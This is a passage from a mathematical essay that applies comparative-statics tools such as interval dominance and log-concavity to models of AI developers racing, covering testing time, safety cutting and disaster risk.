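and both halves of the order follow. If α is constant, the inequality holds for every pair and the payoff has single crossing. A rising α gives more weight to later slopes, and this helps only when later gains make up for earlier losses.

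In the testing example, the slope of V is e^(−λx)·u(x). Replacing the fast rival with the slow one multiplies this slope by e^(0.45x), which is positive and rising whatever the pattern of monthly benefits. Ties aside, a slower rival therefore never shortens testing, however many good and bad phases the tests go through. A lower discount rate has the same effect because it multiplies the slope by a factor of the same form. Arrow and Levhari proved the discount-rate result in 1969 with a more complicated argument that needed extra assumptions.

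The factor e^(0.45x) is also never below 1, so the result still holds when the modeller subtracts a cost c(x) that never falls as testing gets longer. With α at least 1, the gain from x to x′ doesn't shrink for any pair that the order restricts. If x′ is best on the range from x to x′ after subtracting the cost, it was also best before, because no other choice on that range has a higher cost. The gain before subtracting the cost therefore doesn't shrink, and neither does the gain after subtracting it.

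A subsidy for longer tests acts as a cost that decreases in x, and it can reverse the direction in which a rival's speed moves the developer's choice. Suppose a regulator caps testing at three months and pays 7 in advance to any developer that commits to all three. Against the fast rival, testing for three months is worth 10.27 and testing for one month is worth 7.87, so the developer chooses three. Against the slow rival, three months is worth 5.89 and one month is worth 9.75. The developer therefore cuts its testing from three months to one when its rival is slower.

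### Single-peaked payoffs

A payoff that strictly rises to a single peak and strictly falls after it satisfies interval dominance if the peak never shifts to a lower choice as the parameter rises. Any choice beyond the peak is worse than one slightly below it, so interval dominance restricts only pairs of choices on the rising side. At a higher parameter value, the peak is at the same choice or a higher one, so the payoff still rises between the two choices in each pair.

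Single crossing can fail for such payoffs. Quah and Strulovici give the example of a firm that builds capacity before it sells. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 0.2 and each sale brings in 1. In a weak market the firm can sell up to 10 units at no further cost. In a strong market it can sell up to 12, but each sale costs a further 0.7 to supply. The best capacity rises from 10 to 12 when the market strengthens. Yet single crossing fails, because a capacity of 15 earns more than a capacity of 8 in the weak market (7 against 6.4) and less in the strong one (0.6 against 0.8).

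The payoff has to decrease strictly after its peak. If it is flat over some range of testing times, the longest test in that range ties with all the others, so interval dominance requires it to remain at least as good as the shorter ones when the parameter changes. The change may instead make it the worst of them, which would violate interval dominance.

### Releasing before a rival

So far the developer has earned its benefits during testing. Usually the largest payoff comes at release. Let W(x) be the value of releasing after testing for x, including the expected loss from any faults that remain. Let r be the discount rate, and L the value to the developer, at the time, of a rival releasing first. If the rival's hazard is λ, a plan to release at x is worth

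V(x) = ∫₀ˣ λ·L·e^(−(r+λ)s) ds + e^(−(r+λ)x)·W(x)

The first term covers the cases in which the rival comes first. Differentiating gives

V′(x) = e^(−(r+λ)x)·[W′ − rW − λ(W − L)]

A little more testing adds W′ to the release value, delays that value at a cost of rW, and risks exchanging W for L.

If the rival is slower, with hazard λ′ < λ, and W ≥ L, the bracket doesn't fall and the factor in front is multiplied by e^((λ−λ′)x). The new slope is therefore at least e^((λ−λ′)x) times the old one, so the payoff passes the derivative test. Ties aside, a slower rival then never leads to a shorter test. This result doesn't require W to have a particular shape, so W can flatten out and rise again as the developer moves from one kind of test to the next.

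An untested system may well be worth less than L, so W ≥ L often fails when testing is brief. If W rises with testing, the release dates at which W ≥ L form an interval. The modeller can apply the test on that interval, provided it contains the best dates against both rivals.

A lower discount rate r lengthens testing under a weaker condition. It is enough that W is at least zero, whatever a rival's success is worth. Lowering r also multiplies the slope by a rising factor, but in the bracket r multiplies W rather than W − L.

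The rival's hazard and L can also change over time. If the slower rival has the lower hazard at every date, the ratio of the two survival chances rises with x and replaces e^((λ−λ′)x). Quah and Strulovici study a firm whose rival may launch a similar product first. They conclude that the firm launches later if the distribution of the rival's launch date shifts later in the likelihood-ratio sense. The result holds for any loss from being beaten, as long as the firm would have done better by launching on the rival's launch date.

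The argument starts from the developer's payoff given each possible launch date of the rival. These payoffs can violate interval dominance because they are flat after the rival's launch. The conclusion still holds, because a likelihood-ratio shift towards later rival launch dates lowers the rival's hazard at every date, and the expected payoff then passes the derivative test.

### When a faster rival lengthens testing

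Let W = 1 − e^(−x) and r = 0.25. The bracket in V′ falls steadily with x, so the payoff has one peak, at

x\* = ln[(1 + r + λ) / (r + λ(1 − L))]

| Best length of testing | L = 0 | L = 0.8 | L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower rival (λ = 0.25) | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Faster rival (λ = 1) | 0.59 | 1.61 | 1.86 |

When a rival's success is worth nothing to the developer, the faster rival nearly halves the developer's testing time, but at L = 0.9 it makes the developer test for longer. The effect changes direction at L = 1/(1 + r) = 0.8.

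This number comes from the case with no rival, where the developer releases when W′ = rW. At that moment W is exactly 0.8. Adding a rival subtracts λ(W − L) from the bracket. If L is below 0.8, the rival's arrival at that moment would be a loss, so the developer releases earlier. If L is above 0.8, the arrival would be a gain, and a faster rival makes waiting more worthwhile.

L can be this high if the rival is careful and shares the benefits of its system, or if the developer's own release would still carry a substantial risk. Whether faster rivals make the developer stop testing earlier therefore depends on how the developer values losing, and modellers disagree about that value.

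The same condition appears in the theory of stopping with a final payment. The value of the plan equals L plus the value of a project that costs rL per unit of time and pays W − L when the developer stops, all discounted at r + λ. Quah and Strulovici prove that a lower discount rate never makes the optimal stopping time earlier if the final payment is never negative, which here means W ≥ L. Sen showed in 1975 that a negative final payment can reverse the effect of the discount rate. For example, a firm that must pay to close a plant has more reason to delay closing it when it discounts the future more heavily.

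Their theorem also allows the benefits and the final payment to be random, so it covers a developer that decides when to stop as test results come in. If the results never push W below L and are independent of the rival's arrival, a slower rival never makes the developer stop sooner, whatever the tests find. This is no longer guaranteed if the developer can also adjust its effort along the way. Quah and Strulovici give an example with adjustable effort in which the more patient decision maker stops earlier. They also show that the more patient decision maker stops no earlier when the payoff rises with a single state that effort can build up, such as a stock of capital.

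### A leader that races and then pauses

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a stopping decision after which the developer keeps earning profits. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from zero up to a common maximum speed, and a safety threshold advances more slowly than that maximum. There is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

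In the model's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at the speed of safety.

The leader's problem is to choose the distance d at which to pause, starting from a current distance D. Per unit of its current profit, the plan is worth

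R(D) + K(d)·[C(d) − R(d)]

R is the value of racing forever and C the value of pausing. K(d) accounts for discounting, profit growth and the chance of surviving the race from D to d. Let m be the speed of safety as a share of the top speed, γ the rate at which profits grow when both firms race, and η the disaster hazard. The slope with respect to d is then

K(d)/(1 − m) · [1 + (1 − m)·C′(d) − (r − γ + η(d))·C(d)]

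The modeller has to compute the whole ratio, because r appears in the bracket, both directly and through C, as well as in K. It appears in the bracket because the leader keeps earning after it pauses. If r appeared only in K, more patience would multiply the slope by a rising factor, and the leader would race further before pausing.

A numerical case shows that the direction can reverse. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 per unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of its rival's. Safety advances at half the top speed, and the hazard is 1 anywhere above the threshold. The leader is 0.1 above safety. With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh show, the leader either pauses at once or races forever. The two options are worth:

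| | Pause now | Race forever |
|---|---|---|
| r = 3, lead of 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| r = 1.5, lead of 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| r = 1.5, lead of 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The less patient leader races forever and the more patient one pauses immediately, so the payoff cannot satisfy interval dominance with patience as the parameter. Pausing makes a long period of safe profits possible, and a more patient firm values those profits more. This fits the model's broader result that greater patience (a lower discount rate) never shrinks the set of conditions under which the pacing equilibrium exists.

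The size of the lead passes the test because, when pacing on the threshold is worth more than racing from it, the gain from racing further before pausing rises with the lead. A leader that is further ahead therefore races at least as far. A pause lets the follower catch up, and a firm with a larger lead loses more when that happens. In the last two rows of the table, for example, the patient leader goes back to racing when its lead grows from 0.05 to 0.2.

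Patience has a different effect again in an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*. Stopping there is irreversible, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from using it. Once both firms have stopped, no further disaster can occur, and each earns its current profit π forever. If the rival has already stopped, the slope of the remaining firm's payoff is a positive discount factor times

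(π/r)·[G(x) − η(x)]

where G is the proportional rate at which more technology raises profit. The discount rate affects the size of the slope but not its sign, so the peaks stay where they are. The model assumes a single peak, so patience has no effect on when this firm stops. With several peaks, a more patient firm would never move to an earlier one, because the ratio of the slopes rises with x.

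In this model, lowering the hazard at every level of technology passes the derivative test even without the single-peak assumption. It raises the bracket and multiplies the slope by a rising survival ratio, so the remaining firm goes at least as far. Fudenberg and Koh find that the ceiling on equilibrium technology moves in the same direction when firms see each other stop. In one of their examples, extra technology raises profit at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, and the hazard at technology level x is 0.2·e^(0.4x). The ceiling is 3.47, and doubling the hazard lowers it to 1.73.

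### Preemption with safety learning

Tan connects testing time to safety through a learning curve. After safety research of length x, a system is safe with probability 1 − e^(−ρx), where ρ is the learning rate. The first developer to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, collects most of a prize V. The follower receives a share S of the prize. If the system is unsafe, both developers lose D.

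The expected loss from disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it drops out of the difference between their payoffs:

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)·(1 − e^(−ρx))·V − I

In Tan's equilibrium, deployment happens when this difference reaches zero, and that point does not depend on D. With S = 0, V = 4, I = 1 and ρ = 1, leading beats following from x = 0.29 onwards. But deployment has a positive expected value only after x = 0.98 if D = 4, or x = 1.90 if D = 16. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

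This threshold is a point of indifference between two roles, not the peak of a payoff. With a fixed prize, the leader's payoff always rises with x, so a developer that simply maximised it would never deploy. Testing for interval dominance requires a payoff for each release date, and the release-timing formula supplies one. Let W be the leader's payoff, and replace L by the follower's payoff at the date when the rival deploys. With r = 0.25, the best testing times are:

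| | D = 4 | D = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's hazard 1 | 1.32 | 2.05 |
| Rival's hazard 100 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Tan's threshold | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A worse disaster (a larger D) now makes the developer test longer. D still cancels from W − L, but it stays in W′ − rW because more testing makes the developer's own system safer. The slope V′ therefore rises with D at every x, so the payoff has increasing differences in x and D. As the rival's hazard λ grows, the term λ(W − L) dominates the other terms and the best release date approaches Tan's threshold.

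Tan's result that the size of the disaster has no effect therefore depends on treating a decision to wait as a decision to follow. That is reasonable at the end of a race, when a rival can deploy almost at once. If the rival is likely to need another year, the size of the disaster matters a lot.

Once leading beats following, W ≥ L holds from that point on, so a slower rival lengthens testing, as usual. A penalty that falls only on the deployer of an unsafe system also lengthens testing. This penalty doesn't cancel even in Tan's version, where a penalty of 4 would raise the threshold from 0.29 to 0.98.

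### Several choices and noisy warnings

A developer may choose the number of testers as well as the length of testing. Quah and Strulovici (2007), in *Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order*, extend the derivative test to several choices. The inequality must hold for the derivative with respect to each choice, with the same α for all of them, and α must not fall as any choice rises. If the developer pays its testers in advance, W is positive, and losing to the rival is worth nothing, then the change to a slower rival passes this test with α = e^((λ−λ′)x).

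The test alone guarantees only that a slower rival doesn't reduce one choice without increasing the other. For neither choice to fall, the payoff must also satisfy a weaker form of quasisupermodularity. This condition restricts the payoffs of two plans a and b only if a is at least as good as every plan between a ∧ b and a, and it has to hold at only one of the two parameter values. The available plans must form a lattice with no gaps, such as every combination of up to six months and up to fifty testers.

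Developers also have to decide without knowing how dangerous their system is. Suppose that at each level of danger the payoff peaks at a single test length, and that this length is greater for more dangerous systems. More danger usually lowers the payoff from every length of test, so single crossing can fail, as it did for the firm choosing its capacity. Quah and Strulovici show that interval dominance is still enough to fix the direction of the choice. A worse evaluation score therefore never shortens testing if it shifts the odds towards greater danger in the likelihood-ratio sense.

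They also identify which evaluations are worth more to such a developer, using a criterion from the statistician Erich Lehmann. For any score on the old evaluation, each level of danger has a matching score on the new one, at the same percentile. The new evaluation is more accurate if the matching score rises with the danger. If worse scores on the old evaluation indicate greater danger in the likelihood-ratio sense, switching to a more accurate evaluation never lowers the developer's expected payoff, whatever its prior beliefs about the danger.

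## Racing by cutting safety: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman payoff

A developer that keeps testing gives up time for safety. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this trade to a single decision in a model published as a technical report in 2013 and in *AI and Society* in 2016. Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

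A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The enmity e runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and μ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so cutting safety matters less when μ is large.

### Safety under three information conditions

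The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities. The last two columns give the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Teams know | Equilibrium safety (at most 1) | Risk at e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead in capability | 42% | 42% |

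In the first case, a team doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time. All teams then choose the same safety s. If one team cuts s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win gives it an expected payoff of s instead of (1 − e)s. The cut also lowers its payoff by ε whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

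If everyone's capability is public, the second-placed team can overtake a leader with safety s and a capability lead of Δ only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. It then gets s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader can be this safe without provoking a challenge. The leader's safety therefore increases with its lead, rising when its own capability grows and falling when the second-placed team's does.

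The race is never more dangerous when teams know no capabilities, not even their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of the latter two conditions is more dangerous depends on e and μ. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. With public information, a risky winner requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, which remains fairly likely even when μ is large.

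The same reasoning explains why more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five halves the safety a team chooses at any capability below 1.5, from c/1.5 to c/3. The chance of disaster rises from 19 to 44 per cent if μ = 2, but falls from 3 to 1.3 per cent if μ = 5, because the best of five teams is then rarely weak enough to choose less than full safety. In the other two information conditions, Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams only increase the risk.

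This exception relies on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Gan's model, every laboratory adds to the danger. If each has its own fixed hazard, they may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk of doom, given that general AI arrives.

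### Capability and safety at full enmity

In the private-information formula, a team's safety rises with its own capability, but the formula assumes that capabilities are uniformly distributed and that rivals play their equilibrium strategies. The tests below hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, whatever it is. They are derived here from the same payoff and are not results from the paper.

Let F(z) be the chance that the best rival score is no higher than z, and f its density. At full enmity a team gains only from its own success, so its payoff is

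u(s, c) = s·F(c − s)

The payoff is a product, so the log test applies. When the team compares a higher safety level s′ with s, capability c affects the ratio of the two payoffs only through F(c − s′)/F(c − s). That ratio never falls as c rises if F is log-concave, meaning that log F is concave, or equivalently that F/f never falls as the score rises. The payoff is then log-supermodular, so, ties aside, a more capable team never chooses less safety. The team can ignore safety levels that leave no chance of winning, because their payoff is zero.

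The ratio f/F is the proportional gain in the chance of winning from a small increase in score. Under log-concavity, this gain shrinks as the score grows, so an already strong team gets less from cutting safety.

Because log-supermodularity survives any positive factor that depends only on the choice, this result doesn't depend on how well precautions work.

### Which rivals pass the test

*Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) collects results that make it easier to check whether F is log-concave. F is log-concave if its density is either log-concave or decreasing throughout its range. A log-concave F remains log-concave after cutting off part of its range or changing its units.

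| Log-concave F | F not log-concave |
|---|---|
| Uniform, normal, exponential, logistic | Arc-sine, with most weight at the two ends |
| Lognormal | Cauchy and, in the cases they computed, Student's t |
| Pareto, with a long tail of high values | Mirror-image Pareto, with a long tail of low values |

A Pareto distribution, which passes, describes a rival that is usually weak and occasionally brilliant. A mirror-image Pareto describes a rival that usually scores close to its ceiling but sometimes falls far short. Suppose F(z) = 1/(2 − z)³ for scores up to a ceiling of 1. The best safety level is then 1 − c/2 for capabilities c up to 4/3. It falls from 0.75 to 0.5 as capability rises from 0.5 to 1, because each bit of extra score matters more as the team gets closer to the rival's usual level.

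Several rivals are no harder to analyze than one if their scores are independent. The chance of beating them all is then the product of the chances of beating each, and *Log-concavity of a Mixture of Beta Distributions* (2013) notes that products of log-concave functions are log-concave. Mixtures of log-concave functions may not be log-concave, however, and a team's F is a mixture when it faces one rival but doesn't know which of two kinds that rival is.

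### A rival that is either weak or strong

Suppose the rival scores 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, and ties go to the developer. At full enmity the developer has two sensible plans. It can be as safe as possible while still beating a rival that scores 0, or cut safety far enough to beat a rival that scores 1 as well.

| Capability | Beat only the weak version | Beat both versions | Best safety |
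|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | safety 0.9, payoff 0.36 | out of reach | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | safety 1, payoff 0.4 | safety 0.2, payoff 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | safety 1, payoff 0.4 | safety 0.5, payoff 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | not needed | safety 1, payoff 1 | 1 |

A developer with a capability of 1.2 doesn't try to beat the strong rival, because doing so would mean giving up almost all of its safety. Above a capability of 1.4, trying to beat the strong rival is worthwhile, and the developer's safety drops from 1 to 0.4 before rising again. The payoff fails both single crossing and interval dominance, because a safety of 1 is the best choice at a capability of 1.2 but is worse than a safety of 0.5 at a capability of 1.5.

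A stronger rival can also, unexpectedly, lead a developer to raise its safety. If the strong score rises from 1 to 1.6 and the probabilities stay the same, the developer with a capability of 1.5 can no longer beat the strong version. It therefore aims to beat only the weak one and raises its safety from 0.5 to 1. If the strong score rises only to 1.05, the developer still tries to beat the strong version and cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.45.

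### What "stronger" has to mean

In the last example the rival is stronger in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Fixing the direction of the developer's choice requires the stricter condition that f/F is at least as high as before at every score. For distributions with jumps, such as this one, the condition is that the new F divided by the old F never falls as the score rises. In the example this ratio is 1 for scores from 0 up to 1, 0.4 from 1 up to 1.6, and 1 from there on, so the drop at 1 violates the condition.

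When the condition holds, the stronger rival lowers F(c − s′)/F(c − s) for every s′ > s, or leaves it the same. Extra safety becomes relatively less attractive, and, ties aside, the developer never becomes safer. F itself need not be log-concave for this. Three ways of strengthening the opposition give different answers:

- Making the strong score more likely passes. With a capability of 1.2, the developer cuts its safety from 1 to 0.2 if the probability of the strong score rises from 0.6 to 0.9.
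- Adding an independent rival passes, whatever the distributions, because it multiplies F by another function that never falls. This agrees with the private-information equilibrium, where safety at full enmity is c/n.
- Adding the same amount to every rival score is equivalent to subtracting it from the developer's own capability. It therefore passes for every developer only if F is log-concave.

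### When a rival's success has some value

Below full enmity, a team also cares how safe the rival that beats it is. Let σ(z) be the average safety of a best rival that scores z. The payoff is then

u(s, c) = s·F(c − s) + (1 − e)·∫ σ(y)·f(y) dy

where the integral runs over all scores y above c − s. With z = c − s for the team's own score, the slope in s is

f(z)·[F(z)/f(z) − s + (1 − e)·σ(z)]

so it has the sign of the bracket wherever f is positive. A little more safety makes the team's wins more likely to end well, but loses it the races in which it was barely ahead. In those races it gives up s and gets (1 − e)σ(z) instead.

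Suppose F/f and σ both rise with the score. More safety means a lower score, so the bracket falls steadily as s rises, and the payoff has a single peak. More capability raises the bracket at every s, so the peak never moves to a lower s. Once the modeller sets aside safety levels at which the team is certain to lose, interval dominance applies, as it does for any single-peaked payoff whose peak never moves down.

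The published two-team solution gives a check. A rival with capability x chooses safety x/(1 + e) and scores ex/(1 + e). If μ is below 1 + e, these scores are evenly spread from zero, so F/f = z, and a rival that scores z has safety z/e. The bracket becomes

z − s + (1 − e)·z/e = z/e − s

Setting this to zero gives s = (c − s)/e, and therefore s = c/(1 + e), as Armstrong and colleagues found.

The condition on σ does not always hold. In the published solution, high scorers are also safe because they are the capable teams, but a high score can also be a sign of recklessness. Suppose the rival's capability is known to be 1 but its safety is unknown, so a rival that scores z has safety 1 − z. Let F(z) = e^(4(z − 1)) for scores from 0 to 1, where e here is the base of natural logarithms. F/f is then constant at ¼, so F just passes the log test. At full enmity, the team's best safety is ¼ at any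 capability c from 0.8 to 1.2. At an enmity of ½, it is 1.5 − c, which falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over that range. It falls because a more capable team ties with more reckless versions of the rival, and letting those win is worth less to the team.

When enmity is less than full, the conclusion about stronger rivals also needs an extra condition. If the payoff has a single peak both before and after f/F rises, and the new rivals are no safer than the old ones at any given score, then the rise in f/F never increases the safety level at which the payoff peaks.

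Higher enmity is a simpler case. Suppose R(s) is the chance that a rival wins and its project succeeds. Extra safety can only make rivals more likely to win, so R never falls as s rises. The payoff is s·F(c − s) + (1 − e)·R(s), so raising e by δ reduces the gain from moving from s to a higher s′ by δ·(R(s′) − R(s)), which is never negative. Ties aside, higher enmity therefore never makes a team safer, whatever the shapes of F and σ.

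In the published model, the rivals' reactions reinforce this. With two teams, μ below 1.5 and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.6. If only its own enmity rises to 0.75, it cuts safety to 0.54. If the rival's enmity rises too, its equilibrium safety falls to about 0.51.

### Luck, losers and pauses

Later models relaxed several of these assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a state with a lower score win by luck. With scores k₁ and k₂, the first of two states wins with probability

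e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is again the base of natural logarithms. The decisiveness m measures how much a lead in score matters, and the original model is the limit as m grows without bound. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that higher enmity never raises safety in any of the three information conditions, in agreement with the argument above.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that public information can be safer than private information even when enmity is high, if the race is not too decisive. In their plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the ranking of the two switches at m = 6. But their private-information formula appears to be exact only in the fully decisive limit. When μ shrinks to zero, all states have the same capability, so a state learns nothing from knowing its own, and the private-information and no-information formulas ought to agree. At full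 enmity, however, the no-information formula gives a safety of 2/m and the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m, as long as these are below 1. The comparison at moderate decisiveness therefore needs rechecking.

The test with fixed rivals doesn't use that formula. Luck of this kind has the same effect as adding logistic noise to the rival's score. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity*, a 2014 review, gives the theorem that the sum of two independent variables with log-concave distributions also has a log-concave distribution. If the density of the rival's score is log-concave, then F is log-concave after the noise is added, and at full enmity a more capable state is still at least as safe as a less capable one.

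Noise can also make F log-concave when it otherwise would not be. With the weak and strong rival above, this happens at m = 2, because noise blurs the gap between the two scores. At m = 10 the gap remains, and the developer's best safety level drops from 1 at a capability of 1.5 to about 0.62 at 1.7.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race for intercontinental missiles as a case of a state that took risks because it thought it was behind. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the prediction that weaker teams race harder, though the number of missiles measures speed rather than precautions.

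Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk, for example when both sides run dangerous tests. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If the winner's and loser's safety count equally and enmity is full, safety in the no-information case is half what it would be if only the winner's counted, provided the upper limit of 1 doesn't bind in either case.

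Fudenberg and Koh replaced the single decision with a choice of speed at every date. In their model, an equilibrium in which both firms race can exist even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

Roussel and colleagues keep a single decision for each state, to pause or race, but they let a disaster be worse than losing and make the winner partly random. For a fixed action by the rival, a state pauses once the harm from a disaster passes a threshold, which falls as the state's relative capability rises. The leader can therefore pause while the laggard races. In a winner-takes-all race with a capability gap of 0.2 and their lower level of uncertainty, 0.1, the leader pauses against a racing laggard once the harm reaches about 1.35 times the value of a safe win. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.56 times that value.

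## Contests for a prize under shared disaster risk

When luck plays a part in a race, going faster raises a developer's chance of winning but never guarantees a win. Economists call such a race a contest. In the simplest version, a developer with speed x beats a rival with speed y with probability x/(x + y). Whether a faster rival makes the developer speed up depends on how the developer's own speed reduces its payoff.

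### Two ways to pay for speed

Suppose a developer chooses speed x, its rival chooses speed y, and the prize is worth 1. If speed costs money, the developer's payoff is its expected prize minus that cost, such as x/(x + y) − x/16. If speed is free but dangerous, the payoff is the expected prize times the probability of survival, such as x/(x + y)·e^(−x).

| Rival's speed | 1 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
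| Best speed with a bill of x/16 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Best speed with survival chance e^(−x) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The cost of x/16 gives the same best speeds as the earlier example with a prize of 16. With the survival chance, the best speed is (√(y² + 4y) − y)/2, which always rises with the rival's speed y.

The difference comes from whether the developer compares its cost with the absolute or the proportional rise in its chance of winning, p. One per cent more speed raises p by p(1 − p) percentage points, or 1 − p per cent of p. For a developer at speed 1, the absolute rise is 0.25 points against a rival at speed 1 and 0.09 points against a rival at speed 9. The proportional rise is 0.5 per cent against the slower rival and 0.9 per cent against the faster one.

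A bill reduces the payoff by the same amount whatever the rival does, so the developer weighs it against the percentage-point gain in its chance of winning, p. That gain is largest when p is ½. Danger reduces the payoff by the same percentage whatever the rival does, so the developer weighs it against the percentage increase in p, which keeps growing as p falls. A developer that will probably lose has little expected payoff to put at risk, so danger deters it less.

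When the payoff includes a bill, interval dominance still holds for rival speeds y up to 4, because the payoff has a single peak that moves up with y. Single crossing fails even in this range, because a speed of 14 is better than a speed of 0 against a rival at 1 but worse against a rival at 4. For y above 4, the best speed falls as y rises and reaches zero at y = 16.

*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) shows that neither pattern depends on the formula x/(x + y). In its contests, the best performance wins. Kirkegaard assumes that more effort shifts the distribution of performance upwards in the likelihood-ratio sense, and that when effort is already high, a little more of it matters relatively more for passing hard thresholds than easy ones. These assumptions cover the standard contest formulas, including tournaments in which log-concave noise is added to effort.

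If effort has an additive cost and two contestants can choose from the same range of performance distributions, the favourite (with win probability p above ½) gains more from extra effort when its rival works harder, and the underdog gains less. Each contestant's best effort therefore rises and then falls as the rival's effort grows. If their technologies differ, the best effort still has at most one turning point, but it need not be at p = ½.

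Kirkegaard also proves that the chance of winning is log-supermodular in everyone's efforts, for any number of contestants and even when their technologies differ. The earlier result for x/(x + y) therefore holds in all these contests. If a developer's payoff is its chance of winning times its own chance of survival, a faster rival never makes the developer slow down, ties aside.

The opposite reactions of the favourite and the underdog go back to Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987), which studies contests where one side can commit to its effort first. A favourite that moves first commits to more effort than it would choose in a simultaneous contest, and an underdog that moves first commits to less.

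### Payoffs with both kinds of cost

The payoff of Jensen and colleagues has both a survival chance and a compute bill. Hold every developer's spending on safety fixed, along with the rivals' chances of avoiding a disaster. As before, σi is the developer's own chance of causing no disaster, d is its loss from one, and θ measures how fast performance erodes safety. Apart from a constant, the bill and the rivals' survival chances, the payoff is σi·(p + d). One per cent more performance raises this by an amount proportional to

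p(1 − p) − θ(1 − σi)(p + d)

A faster rival lowers p, which raises the expression if p is above ½·[1 − θ(1 − σi)] and lowers it if p is below. With θ = 0, performance costs only money and the cutoff is ½, as in Kirkegaard's contests. With θ = 1 and σi = 0.6, the cutoff is 0.3. The more that speed brings danger instead of expense, the weaker a developer can be and still speed up in response to a faster rival. This cutoff follows from the payoff, though Jensen and colleagues do not derive it.

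A loss in a disaster complicates the multiplicative case even when there is no bill. If the developer loses d whenever its haste causes a disaster, its payoff is

e^(−x)·p − (1 − e^(−x))·d = e^(−x)·(p + d) − d

The constant −d does not affect the choice, so the developer acts as if it keeps d whenever there is no disaster, whoever wins. With d = 1, its best speed is 0.15 against a rival at 0.1, 0.17 against a rival at 0.2, and zero against a rival at 1. The developer now has d to protect even when it expects to lose the race, so it chooses a speed of zero against a fast enough rival.

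### Gan's payoff

Gan builds a stake of this kind into a model with N laboratories. Each laboratory chooses a constant share x of its compute for capability research. Another 5 per cent of its compute goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers.

**Arrival.** A laboratory arrives when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Its compute doubles every six months whatever it does, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given capability. In the baseline calibration the arrival date T, in months, satisfies

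2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x)

With a research share of 50 per cent, arrival takes 18 months. Halving the share delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because a slower laboratory has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

Using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each increase in capability. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both risks. Let H(x) be a laboratory's total hazard along the path with research share x. The industry's hazard is the average of H over all laboratories, and the probability that everyone survives is e raised to minus that average.

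Each laboratory's chance p of winning the commercial prize is proportional to e^(−κT), where T is its arrival date in months. Only differences in arrival dates matter, and each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a given rival by e^κ. The fitted value of κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

The winner gets a prize Π, and every laboratory keeps a stake B unless there is a disaster. With a discount rate r, a laboratory's payoff is

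(chance that everyone survives) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B)

The logarithm of this payoff is

−H(x)/N − r·T(x) + log(Πp + B) − (the rivals' total H)/N

The last term does not depend on x, so the rivals' hazard does not affect the choice of x, and neither does any other factor that scales the whole payoff. Only log(Πp + B) links one laboratory's speed to another's.

### The cutoff

A small lead of one month raises p by about κp(1 − p). It therefore raises Πp + B by a proportion of about κ·G(p), where

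G(p) = Πp(1 − p)/(Πp + B)

A faster rival lowers p, so it makes speed more attractive exactly where G rises as p falls. The slope of G has the same sign as B(1 − 2p) − Πp². Setting this to zero gives the cutoff

p\* = (−B + √(B² + ΠB))/Π

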